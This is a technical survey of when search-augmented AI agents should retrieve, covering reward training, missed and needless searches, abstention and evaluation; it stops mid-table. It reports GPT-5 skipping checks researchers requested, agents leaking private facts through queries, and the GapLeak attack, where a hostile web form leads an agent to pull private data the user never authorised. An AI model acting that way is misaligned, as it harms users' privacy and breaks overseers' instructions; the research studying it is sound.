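- answer in an invalid format: −0.1

The next table applies the formula to right answers with at most one search.

| What the model did | Probably couldn't answer alone (s = 0.1) | Probably could (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
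| Answered without searching | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Searched and relied on the result (d = 0.9) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Searched but ignored the result (d = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.01 |

With d = 0.9, a right answer after one search earns more than a right answer without a search as long as s is below about 0.52. Any right answer earns far more than a wrong one, so the model can't gain by skipping a search it needs to answer correctly.

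The probes quickly go out of date because training changes the activations they take as input. Cheng and colleagues refit them about every 25 training steps. When they kept the original probes until step 150, the AUROC of the probe for s fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Refitted probes scored about 0.8.

The table shows accuracy and searches per question for Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions. Cheng and colleagues trained all the methods themselves and modified Search-R1 by adding a bonus for direct answers.

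| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to search, no training | 25.0%, 2.22 searches | 35.2%, 2.17 searches |
| Search-R1 | 35.2%, 3.28 searches | 41.7%, 3.09 searches |
| SAAS | 42.8%, 2.12 searches | 48.6%, 2.05 searches |
| Search-G1 | 45.3%, 2.09 searches | 51.2%, 1.86 searches |

Search-G1's improvement over Search-R1 is well supported, but its lead of under two points over Search-E1, the most accurate competitor (43.7% and 49.5%), could be due to chance. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. On this dataset with the 3B model, SAAS made 0.72 searches per question in its own paper but 2.12 when Cheng and colleagues adapted it to their set-up.

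One test of whether answers relied on evidence was to replace the key fact in the retrieved text. The 3B Search-G1 agent kept its original answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 4.5% for SAAS and 4.9% for Search-R1. All three agents nearly always followed the text, which left little room for improvement. Human reviewers also checked both Search-G1 and an agent that GPT-5 had graded during training on the same 600 questions. They found that 36.0% of Search-G1's answers were both correct and supported by evidence, about the same as the other agent's 35.5%.

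Rewarding the use of evidence also makes the agent search more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing that part of the reward cut the 3B model's searches from 2.81 to 1.99 per question and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Search-G1 therefore suits tasks where the answer must rest on a source, while SAAS suits tasks where searches are expensive and occasional errors are tolerable.

### Training a legal agent to choose its source

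An agent can also learn which legal source to search. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict prison sentences in Chinese criminal cases. Whenever the model needs information, it writes a query and names a source: statutes, legal books, past cases or sentencing guidelines.

In one case, a man in Hunan province defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan. The statute sets three to ten years in prison for fraud involving a "huge" amount but doesn't define the term. The provincial guidelines do, and they put 50,000 yuan in that category. An agent that searched only the statutes would find a relevant rule but couldn't tell whether it applied.

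The reward depends mostly on whether the agent predicts which of ten ranges the criminal sentence falls in. A fifth of it comes from another model's rating of how well the agent identified the factors that affect the sentence. Searching does not reduce the reward.

On the CJO22 test set, the trained agent chose the right sentencing range in 44.3% of cases, compared with 29.0% for the same model with retrieval but no such training. Much of that gain comes from learning how courts sentence, since ordinary fine-tuning without retrieval reached 37.6%. Access to several sources probably added a few points, because at the last training step where both were compared, the full system scored 38.4% and a version limited to statutes scored 35.1%.

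None of these training methods enables a model to detect that the law has changed since its training, so a legal agent should combine them with fixed rules. A simple program or instruction can enforce the legal defaults given earlier, and the trained model can decide whether to retrieve sources for the remaining questions.

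## Finding answers given too soon

False confidence is hard to spot in a finished answer, because an agent that searched too little writes as fluently as one that searched enough. It is easier to spot in the log of the agent's steps, which records the question, each query, the retrieved text and the final answer. A developer can use the log to check whether each fact in the answer has a source. The table shows four common causes, with examples from earlier sections.

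| Cause | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned something that has since changed | The agent gives the tenant the old notice period | A current rule or figure in the answer, but no search and no dated source |
| A familiar question has one altered detail | A worker in Belfast asks about unfair dismissal and gets the British rule | "Belfast" is in the question but in none of the queries, and the source covers only Great Britain |
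| A partial context looks complete | The agent applies section 108(1) without its exceptions | The text refers to another provision that the agent never opened |
| The search stopped at the first supporting page | The agent finds out who directed *Home Alone*, then guesses where he was born | Fewer searches than facts needed, and a fact in the answer that no search result contains |

Developers can use these signs to choose which answers to check. The signs don't prove an error, since the model may have supplied the missing fact correctly from its parametric knowledge.

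A model that answers from memory can give badly outdated share prices. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large companies. Without live quotes, its answers were off by 210% on average. It gave $1,630 for Alphabet and $3,400 for Amazon, when the real prices were about $323 and $254. Its figures match prices from before the two companies split their shares. When given live quotes, the model reported all ten prices correctly.

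The evidence on altered details is less direct. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) identifies runs on chemistry questions in which the search fixed on a similar but wrong term, such as "benzylic" instead of "phenoxyl". Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others, though harder questions may account for part of the gap. The study also doesn't show how often a model overlooks a changed detail when it answers without searching.

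### Needed tools left unused

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents fail to use a tool they need and how often they use one they don't. Its benchmark, KAware, has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 need a tool at every step, 368 at some steps and 398 at none. A step needs a tool if, for example, it involves live or private data, heavy computation or an action such as sending an email, so the benchmark covers more than retrieval.

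Each model faces each task twice. The first time, it only states which of the available tools it needs. The second time, it carries out the task as it sees fit. The researchers then compare its tools with the right ones:

- Underuse is the number of needed tools it left out, divided by the number of different tools that it used or needed.
- Overuse is the number of unneeded tools it used, divided by the same total.

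Suppose a task needs a weather tool and a calendar, but the agent uses the weather tool and a translator. Of the three tools needed or used, the agent missed one and used one it didn't need, so underuse and overuse are both one third.

The table gives the average percentages for 11 of the 18 model versions when they carried out the tasks.

| Model | Underuse, every step needs a tool | Underuse, some steps do | Overuse, no step does |
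|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 37 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 34 | 54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 | 23 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 11 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 16 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 36 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 21 | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 3 | 28 | 81 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 6 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 3 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 4 | 26 | 86 |

Models that seldom left out a needed tool tended to call tools when they needed none. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest underuse of the 18 models, but its overuse was twice that of GPT-5. GPT-5 had the best combined score on the benchmark, although it left out about a fifth of the tools in tasks that needed them throughout. A developer who is mainly worried about missed retrieval should therefore look at underuse separately from the combined score.

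On tasks where only some steps need a tool, GPT-5 named exactly the right set of tools 82% of the time but used exactly the right set only 9% of the time. A developer can therefore ask the model to list the tools it needs first, then compare the list with the log.

Such lists are not always reliable, however. On tasks that need tools throughout, every model named at least 96% of the right tools, but the prompt apparently offered only tools that the task needed, so a model could score 100% by naming them all. Qwen3-235B scored 99%, but it also requested tools in 92% of the tasks that needed none.

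### Searches that end early

Astaraki and colleagues studied agents that search but may stop too soon. They tested 11 model versions from 2024 and 2025 on 1,186 chemistry questions, each of which requires a chain of one to four facts. The program always ran one search, and the model could then answer or search again, up to a limit of five searches. For each model, the results below exclude the questions it could answer without any text.

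A run counted as stopping too early if the model made fewer searches than the chain had links and its evidence was weak. Evidence was weak if the search results covered less than 80% of the links or supported less than 60% of the sentences in the model's interim answers. A run counted as stopping too late if an earlier step already had enough evidence.

| When the model stopped | Average accuracy |
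|---|---|
| Too early | 61.5% |
| Too late | 73.2% |
| At the right point | 74.2% |

Stopping late wasted searches but hardly affected accuracy, while stopping early was associated with accuracy about 13 points lower. Some of that loss may be due to the questions themselves, because most models stopped early more often on questions with longer chains. Missing a link altogether was associated with a larger drop, from 77.9% accuracy when the searches found something on every link to 49.2% when they missed at least one.

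GPT-5 was the most prone to stopping early on chains of three or four links, and often answered after a single search however long the chain was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after one search mostly on chains of one or two links. On questions each model had got wrong even when given all the right paragraphs, GPT-5's one-search answers were right about 64% of the time and Claude's 79%.

GPT-5 also skipped checks the researchers had asked for. On 124 of the 390 multi-link questions it could answer without any text, it stopped after the first search without evidence for every link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did this. A lawyer who needs a source for each step would still be missing at least one, even though stopping there isn't a missed retrieval if the final answer is right.

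On average, the retrieved text contained the right answer in 87.3% of wrong answers, but the model failed to use it, so longer searches would not have corrected most of the errors. Before making an agent search more, a developer should check whether the log already contains the answer.

### Whether the evidence was missing or misread

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built this check into a fact-checking system. They separated retrieval, which finds passages, from search control, which decides whether to search again, and from judgement, which turns the passages into a verdict. If the judge's reply doesn't support the verdict, a set of rules changes it to "not enough information". By saving the passages that reached the judge, they could see where each error arose.

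They tested 293 claims, about two thirds of them based on Wikipedia and the rest taken from real-world fact-checks. Qwen 3.5 9B was the judge. The system first searched small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had picked out, then full collections made up of a complete copy of Wikipedia and archives of web pages. The table covers errors on the 228 claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence, with one search per claim.

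| What happened to the evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but cut it before judgement | 2 | 3 |
| It reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |

In the small collections, nearly every error arose after the search. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, although the judge had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. One of these claims was that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that this was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Someone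 who saw only that final answer might wrongly conclude that the agent needed another search.

In the full collections, missing evidence was the larger problem. The table may understate it, because for the real-world claims the researchers could check only whether the judge received something from each cited page, not whether it was the right passage.

Letting an agent choose its own searches didn't clearly help. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent made about nine model calls per claim and was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search, a difference that could be chance.

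The study also shows that a system can mistake on-topic text for sufficient evidence. For 65 Wikipedia claims, the right verdict was "not enough information". In the small collections, the system got 1 of 39 claims wrong when the collection held nothing on the subject, but 15 of 26 wrong when it held evidence about a related claim. In the full collection, which has pages on all these subjects, it got 51 of the 65 wrong, nearly always by giving a definite verdict. This fits the fall in abstention that Joren and colleagues saw when they supplied context. But Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those definite verdicts rested on good evidence that the annotators had missed.

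### Confidence in the route

Some routers report confidence in where to look, which is easily mistaken for confidence in the answer. Rajpurohit and colleagues built FinVeriQA, which answers questions about public companies. A small model called Laya picks one of five routes, such as calculating figures or assessing the tone of a report. Other programs collect the evidence, and Mistral-7B writes the answer. A final program checks that every number appears in the calculated notes and that every cited item exists.

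When the researchers asked "How did NVIDIA's revenue and margins change last quarter?", Laya chose the right route with a confidence of 0.87. But the program supplying data for that route was still reading a sample file about AMD. The answer presented AMD's revenue as NVIDIA's and didn't mention margins. Laya also chose the right route for a question about the tone of Alphabet's annual report, again with a confidence of 0.87, and the answer was again about AMD. Both answers passed the final check on the first attempt, because the numbers matched the notes on AMD.

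The 0.87 is the estimated chance that the route suits the question, not p, the chance that the answer is right, so a developer shouldn't compare it with the retrieval threshold. The log from the Alphabet run would have been a better warning, because it listed stored items whose names began with "amd", and a simple program could have compared the company in the question with the company in the evidence.

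### Decisions that go out of date

An agent can also be right to stop searching and still act wrongly later. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that the substation supplying the restaurant's district will shut down at 19:50. The choice is now wrong, although nothing was wrong with the original search. The log shows a long gap between the last search and the action, with no check in between.

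Even fresh evidence can go out of date before the agent acts. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ and the agent acts a time D after deciding, the chance that the fact still holds is at most e<sup>−λD</sup>, even if the agent verified it when it decided. For a fact that changes once every 100 hours on average, that chance is at most 79% after 24 hours. Law doesn't change at a constant rate, but many legal changes have a start date known in advance. An agent planning a dismissal for January 2027 can find the six-month rule in December 2026, before it takes effect.

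The researchers' remedy is to keep a record of each open decision, noting when the agent will act and what the decision depends on. When the agent decides, a model also writes a few "watch conditions" describing events that would upset the plan. A search program compares each new notice with these records and passes on the matches. The model reviews the decision shortly before it becomes final.

They tested this on 128 fictional decisions, half of which needed to change. The table gives the percentage that were right in the end.

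| New notices the model read | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Those matching the text of the decision | 78.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Those matching the text or the watch conditions | 91.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| All of them | 91.4 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Only those related to the decision, selected using the answer key | 99.2 | 70.3 | 59.4 |

The watch conditions helped because many notices named only something the restaurant or its district depended on. The two weaker models had a different problem. They almost always changed a decision when they should, but also often when they shouldn't. Even with the ideal selection of notices, both abandoned all 16 plans for which the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept all 16.

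### Remedies and their costs

A date check, like the one for legal sources, is the cheapest remedy. Merimi and colleagues used one to discard notices of disruptions that would start after the activity had ended. In a separate test on 75 decisions, it raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, a gain that could be due to chance, and did not change the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-6.1 Sol. It also saved money, because the models had less to read. The check works only if the source states a date.

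In one set-up, Pavlíček and colleagues had the model assess after each search whether the passages were enough and, if not, identify what was missing. This took 2.3 to 2.7 model calls per claim in the full collections, compared with about one for a single search. In one run, the check corrected five of 293 verdicts and made five correct ones wrong. In a repeat designed to reduce random variation, it corrected seven and made one wrong.

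A second judge also helps little if it reads the same faulty text. Rajpurohit and colleagues altered one figure in each of 60 passages from company filings and had Mistral-7B answer questions from them. All the answers were wrong. Checking whether the answer's figure appeared in the altered passage caught 35% of them, and checking it against the original passage caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit, because in practice the second source may also be wrong. Asking the model each question five times didn't help, because its answers agreed with one another about as often as when it read the unaltered passages.

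Requiring a quotation makes the agent show where each fact comes from, and a program can confirm that the quoted words are in the source. When Pavlíček and colleagues required one for every step of a search, the system made eight to ten model calls per claim, and accuracy in the small collections fell by 14 to 23 points. Much of the loss came from the 9-billion-parameter model failing to reply in the required format, so a stronger model might do better. A quotation also can't show that the model picked the right fact. With the unaltered company filings, half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong, and neither check on figures caught any of the errors.

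Strict rules about evidence can also remove correct answers. One rule in the fact-checking system required an extra review whenever a claim seemed to report what someone had said. In the small collections, the review blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. It also examined a claim about revenue going to Nigerian states, because the program treated "states" as a verb. When a check fails, the agent should therefore try again or search before it abstains.

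Re-checking before acting takes at least one more model call, plus any new search. In the test on 75 decisions, Claude read about 2,000 tokens per decision when a search program selected the notices and 8,100 when Claude read them all. Needless changes of plan may be a bigger drawback. In the test on 128 decisions, Claude kept at least 87.5% of the plans that didn't need to change, however the system selected the notices. Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B kept fewer than half whenever a search program selected them. With a weaker model, a developer should have a program check the dates first and have the agent ask the user before changing anything important.

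## Finding needless retrieval

Needless retrieval is easier to spot than false confidence, because the log lists every search. The developer still has to work out which searches the agent could have skipped. *CARE-PO* (2026), which deals with tool calls in general, has a judge model examine each call and label it redundant if the agent could have dropped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. These calls take three forms:

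- The result adds nothing relevant to the task.
- The agent repeats an earlier call almost word for word and gets almost the same result. A simple program can detect this by comparing the words in the two calls and in their results.
- A result contains a useful clue, but the agent ignores it and searches for something else.

A judge that reads the whole log has the benefit of hindsight, so it may reject a search that was sensible when the agent made it. Rerunning the agent with fewer searches gives firmer evidence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a paper from Apple and Duke University, did this with questions that six models had answered correctly. Each model answered again with only its first few results. The models had made 0.62 searches per question on average but needed only 0.36, so about 41% of the searches were needless. (The paper's figure of 70.5% is the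 excess divided by the number needed.) The test covers only questions that the models got right, and a model may sometimes have been right by luck after fewer searches.

Some commercial models rarely search for well-known facts. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about such facts and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only two of the well-known-fact questions and on at least 90% of the news questions. The wording made it easier to decide when to search, because a year or a word such as "recent" appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one of the well-known-fact questions. Both models made worse decisions about whether to search on news questions without such a cue. The study therefore doesn't show how they would handle facts they had only partly learned.

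### How extra text spoils answers

A needless search would waste only time and money if models ignored text they didn't need. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Lost in the Noise* by adding text to questions that models could often answer without it. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on three sets of questions.

| Text added | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
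| None | 65.6 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| A random document | 65.1 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Misleading text written for the question | 64.0 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

The random document did little harm here. The misleading text did a lot of harm on two of the three sets, but an LLM had written it to resemble useful evidence. Ordinary search results probably fall in between, since they are usually on topic but seldom designed to mislead. Tools improved the models' scores when there was no added text but lowered them when there was. The researchers think that agents rely on whatever a tool returns and carry early mistakes into later steps.

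Small models are much easier to distract. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) identified the questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly with no retrieved text. Adding ordinary search results made it wrong on 51% of them (b = 0.51), and even adding a passage that contained the answer's wording made it wrong on 42%. Search results corrected only 8% of the answers that had been wrong (f = 0.08). At these rates, even if a search took no time or money, it would help only when p is below 0.14. Pandey used a compressed version of the model, searched about 2% of English Wikipedia, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected wording, so a better system would do less damage.

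In a long context, a few misleading passages can cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested the same model at different context lengths, mixing easy distractors with hard, misleading ones. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions was 87.0% with only easy distractors, 72.5% when a tenth were hard, and 62.5% when four fifths were. At 4,000 tokens, making a tenth of the distractors hard had no effect. An agent that discards useless results after each search should therefore be safer than one that keeps everything.

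Training can also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such documents lowered its model's factual scores by 30–40%. Training the model on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%.

Search can mislead an agent even when the agent needs it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts that change quickly. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without search and 70.1% with its built-in search. With third-party search tools it answered only 36.1% and 41.0% correctly, which is worse than without search. A developer should therefore measure f and b separately for each search tool.

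To find out why the best systems still failed, the researchers reran each failed question with only the pages that contained the answer, then added the other search results back. In the most common type of failure, the model succeeded with the right pages alone but failed when it also had conflicting ones. Some misleading pages are out of date. Others are newer than the right page but answer a different question, such as who has won most often in the United States when the user asked about the whole world. Choosing the newest page is therefore not a safe rule. In law, too, the newest page may describe another country's statute.

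The harm also varies by subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested forecasting and found that search consistently helped in economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and science.

### What searches reveal about the user

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent can leak private information through its queries as well as its answers. If a solicitor's agent searches for a client's name together with "whistleblower dismissal", the search provider learns something about the case.

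Several harmless-looking queries can also reveal a secret when read together. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent working for a company called Lee's Market. The agent searches twice for the company's growth in online traffic in 2020, then asks in which year Instagram's share of something was 15%. An observer could guess that 15% was the growth figure, which the agent had found in a private document.

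In one study, researchers built 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine private company documents with web pages, and had another model try to infer private facts from the agent's web queries alone.

| Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked a private fact | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

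Making fewer queries gives an observer less information, but how the queries are worded matters more. The model trained to avoid leaks made more queries than the untrained one, yet it named the company in 17% of them instead of 43%. Warning the untrained model about leaks lowered its rate only to 25.5%. These rates are close to a worst case, because the observer saw every query in order and the researchers designed the tasks so that web searches would depend on private facts. A developer can also have a program remove names from queries before they leave the system. Combined with the privacy training, this cut leaks to 1.1% of runs, but the share of tasks solved fell to 52.6%.

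*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) warns that a website may be able to infer a user's interests from what the agent searches for and opens next. A hostile site can also prompt the agent to retrieve private data. *GapLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which a web form requests a detail that the user hasn't provided. The agent should ask the user for it, but instead looks in places the user never authorised, such as the order history in a logged-in account, and may expose what it finds.

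### Searching for answers that don't exist

A search is also needless when the question has no definite answer, and it can lead the model to give one anyway. Without a search tool, Kimi-K2 correctly replied that nobody has verified the location of Atlantis, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

That example comes from the Apple and Duke study, whose test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable, and the researchers matched them with answerable questions of similar wording and length. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on all the questions, first without search and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches each. Asking for a missing detail or correcting a false assumption counted as abstaining.

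On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative. The absolute changes are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

| Why there is no definite answer | Unanswerable questions | Example | Abstained without search | Abstained with search |
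|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows it | 146 | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 192 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing detail | 256 | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall in abstention. Its rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Those eight gained about 13 points on answerable questions, so search did far more good than harm for most models, even though half the test questions had no answer. The models' bigger weakness was answering nearly half of the unanswerable questions even without search.

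GPT-4o-mini classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 84 of 100 responses, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

The source of the search results also affected abstention. Correct abstention across six of the models was 50.2% with current Wikipedia, 50.1% with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, 47.9% with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 46.5% with live web search. Accuracy on answerable questions was slightly lower with the noisy pages (70.1%) than with Wikipedia (71.4%). The noisy pages mainly raised the cost per correct response, by a factor of 3.6. The researchers attribute this to extra searches, although longer search results would also raise the cost.

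Few sources state that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the passages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when every passage gave such a sign, and at most 20% of the time when none did. Part of that gap may be because searches on the most obviously flawed questions also tend to return pages that expose the flaw. A legal agent is likely to have the same difficulty, since few pages state that no court has decided a point.

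Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight others. When the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question. When they were unanswerable, its abstention rate stayed steady or rose slightly. A separate router that reads only the current question and the facts it needs should be less affected by earlier questions than a model that reads the whole conversation.

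The researchers tried four remedies on six models. Three changed the prompt, and the fourth supplemented the collection with artificial pages explaining why certain information was unavailable.

| Remedy | Answerable questions right | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that a question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| The same, with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
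| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add the artificial pages | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The prompts raised average accuracy by 10 to 13 points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by less than two on answerable ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the prompts help overall when more than about 13% of users' questions are unanswerable. Some models lost much more accuracy on answerable questions. The simple instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 5.5 points. A developer should therefore test the prompt on the chosen model, with a realistic share of unanswerable questions.

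### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare costs, the Apple and Duke researchers introduced Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the total cost of a set of questions divided by the number of correct responses. A correct response is either a right answer or a correct abstention. The cost of one question is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches.

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. For each, it writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once, for a weighted total of 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. If eight answers are correct, TPC is 10,000 / 8 = 1,250. Without search, the same agent might write 100 tokens and read 200 for each question, for a weighted total of 100 + 50 = 150, and get six right. TPC is then 1,500 / 6 = 250.

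The version without search has the better TPC, but it makes two more mistakes. Avoiding each of them takes 4,250 tokens, and TPC can't show whether that is worthwhile because it doesn't include the harm a wrong answer does. In the study, search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765 even though it produced more correct responses. A developer who minimised only TPC would probably turn search off.

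TPC is more useful for finding where further searching stops helping. With o4-mini's own search tool, raising the limit from zero to three searches increased the average of answer and abstention accuracy from 57.4% to 60.9%. Raising it to 19 brought no further gain, while TPC rose from 4,661 to 9,120.

The weight of 500 for a search also seems too low. The paper bases it on prices of $0.60 per million tokens written and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. With a weight of 8,300, TPC in the example with search would be about 11,000. Developers should use their own prices and report accuracy alongside TPC.

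### Tool calls on problems the model can already solve

Zeng and colleagues studied needless use of a different tool, a program that runs Python code. Their main test used grade-school math problems. A problem counted as easy for a model if the model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts, and as hard otherwise. The table gives averages for six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

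| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per problem | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy without the tool | 93.2% | 16.4% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 86.4% | 46.0% |

The models called the tool about as often on easy problems as on hard ones, and they did worse with it on the easy ones. Part of that drop could come from how the researchers sorted the problems, since a model will have solved some "easy" ones by luck. Combining the two groups removes this effect, but five of the six models were still 2 to 10 points less accurate with the tool. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, though 36% is surprisingly low for grade-school problems.

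GPT-5.2's accuracy on easy problems fell by 4.3 points, although it called the tool only about once in every ten of them, so the calls may not explain the whole loss. The different prompt may have contributed.

These results apply to search only by analogy. Running code gives an exact result, whereas a search can return false or irrelevant text. A search can also supply facts that reasoning cannot produce. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to search engines.

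They offer two explanations for the needless calls. One is that models misjudge what they can do alone. To test this, the researchers had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without the tool, then compared its success rate with its tool use. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls each even on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, and it often made no call on problems it almost never solved alone.

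They then trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over solutions with many. Accuracy rose slightly, while calls fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for ReTool-32B, which had already been trained to use tools. This confirms that many of the calls were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that misjudgment caused them, because this training would probably reduce calls whatever the cause.

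The other explanation is that training rewards only correct answers. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls on difficult competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. Across three test sets, calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For a 32B model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. This is better evidence of a cause because the reward was the main change, although the researchers also had the model make more attempts at each problem. A similar penalty worked badly when Tang and colleagues trained search agents, which is another reason not to assume that results for calculation apply to search.

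### Searching to check an answer

A search that leaves the answer unchanged may still be worth running as a check. The Apple and Duke researchers accept that the right amount of searching depends on the task, noting that longer searches can be justified in medical diagnosis if they make errors less likely, and that legal research demands exhaustive coverage. The threshold rule also supports more searching when errors would be very serious, and in law the search may also provide a citation that the reader needs.

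A check is useful only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), turning search on made models 27 to 42 points more accurate at checking claims. This strongly supports searching once, but it doesn't show whether searching again helps.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested follow-up searches in their fact-checking system, and even in the better run the net gain was only about 2 percentage points. At that rate, the extra check is worthwhile only if an error is at least 50 times as bad as having to run the check. Wrong legal advice could easily be that bad, but a wrong answer to a trivia question would not.

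The follow-up searches achieved so little partly because they rarely found anything new. For 19 Wikipedia claims, the first search missed some of the evidence that was in the collection, and the follow-up searches found the rest for at most three claims. An agent checking an answer should therefore look in a different kind of source, such as the official text of a statute after reading a law firm's summary.

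When an agent searches, it should also open the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had read only the short extracts on the results page, and 1.3% of the time when it had opened a page and cited it. The questions in the two groups may have differed, but opening a page takes little effort and lets the agent check the page's date.

Finally, the agent needs a rule for when a retrieved source should change its answer. Checking may make a model less accurate if its answer is already very likely to be right and it readily adopts whatever it reads. A developer can reduce this risk by telling the agent to change its answer only if the new source directly contradicts it and is at least as authoritative and up to date as the old source. For confidential matters, the agent should check a local copy of the law where possible, so that no query leaves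 the system.

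## Testing the decision against known answers

To measure missed and needless retrieval, a developer needs questions with known answers and has to run each one both with and without retrieval.

### Running every question both ways

The test has six steps:

1. Collect questions that resemble the ones users ask, including some that nobody can answer. Use some of them to set thresholds, and keep those out of the final test.
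2. Run each question closed-book, with the search tool switched off. Telling the model not to search isn't enough, because it may search anyway.
3. Run it again with at least one search forced, keeping the model, the rest of the prompt and any supplied text the same.
4. Repeat both runs several times, since answers vary.
5. Score every answer against the ground truth, without telling the scorer which kind of run it came from.
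6. Let the router choose for each question, then look up how the chosen kind of run turned out.

A developer can try many thresholds by looking up results, without running the model again. The finished agent may still behave differently from its separate parts. In the test by Shakya and colleagues, for example, offering a search tool seemed to change accuracy even on problems where the model never searched, so the developer should also run the complete agent on the same questions.

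If an agent can search several times, each later decision to search needs its own label. *Beyond the Query* (2026) gets these labels by running its system before and after each optional retrieval step. A developer can do the same by saving the agent's state after a search, having it answer from that state, and then having it search once more and answer again.

### The four outcomes

With one run of each kind, every question falls into one of four groups. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 questions.

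| Result of the two runs | Best action | Questions | Router retrieves on | Router gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
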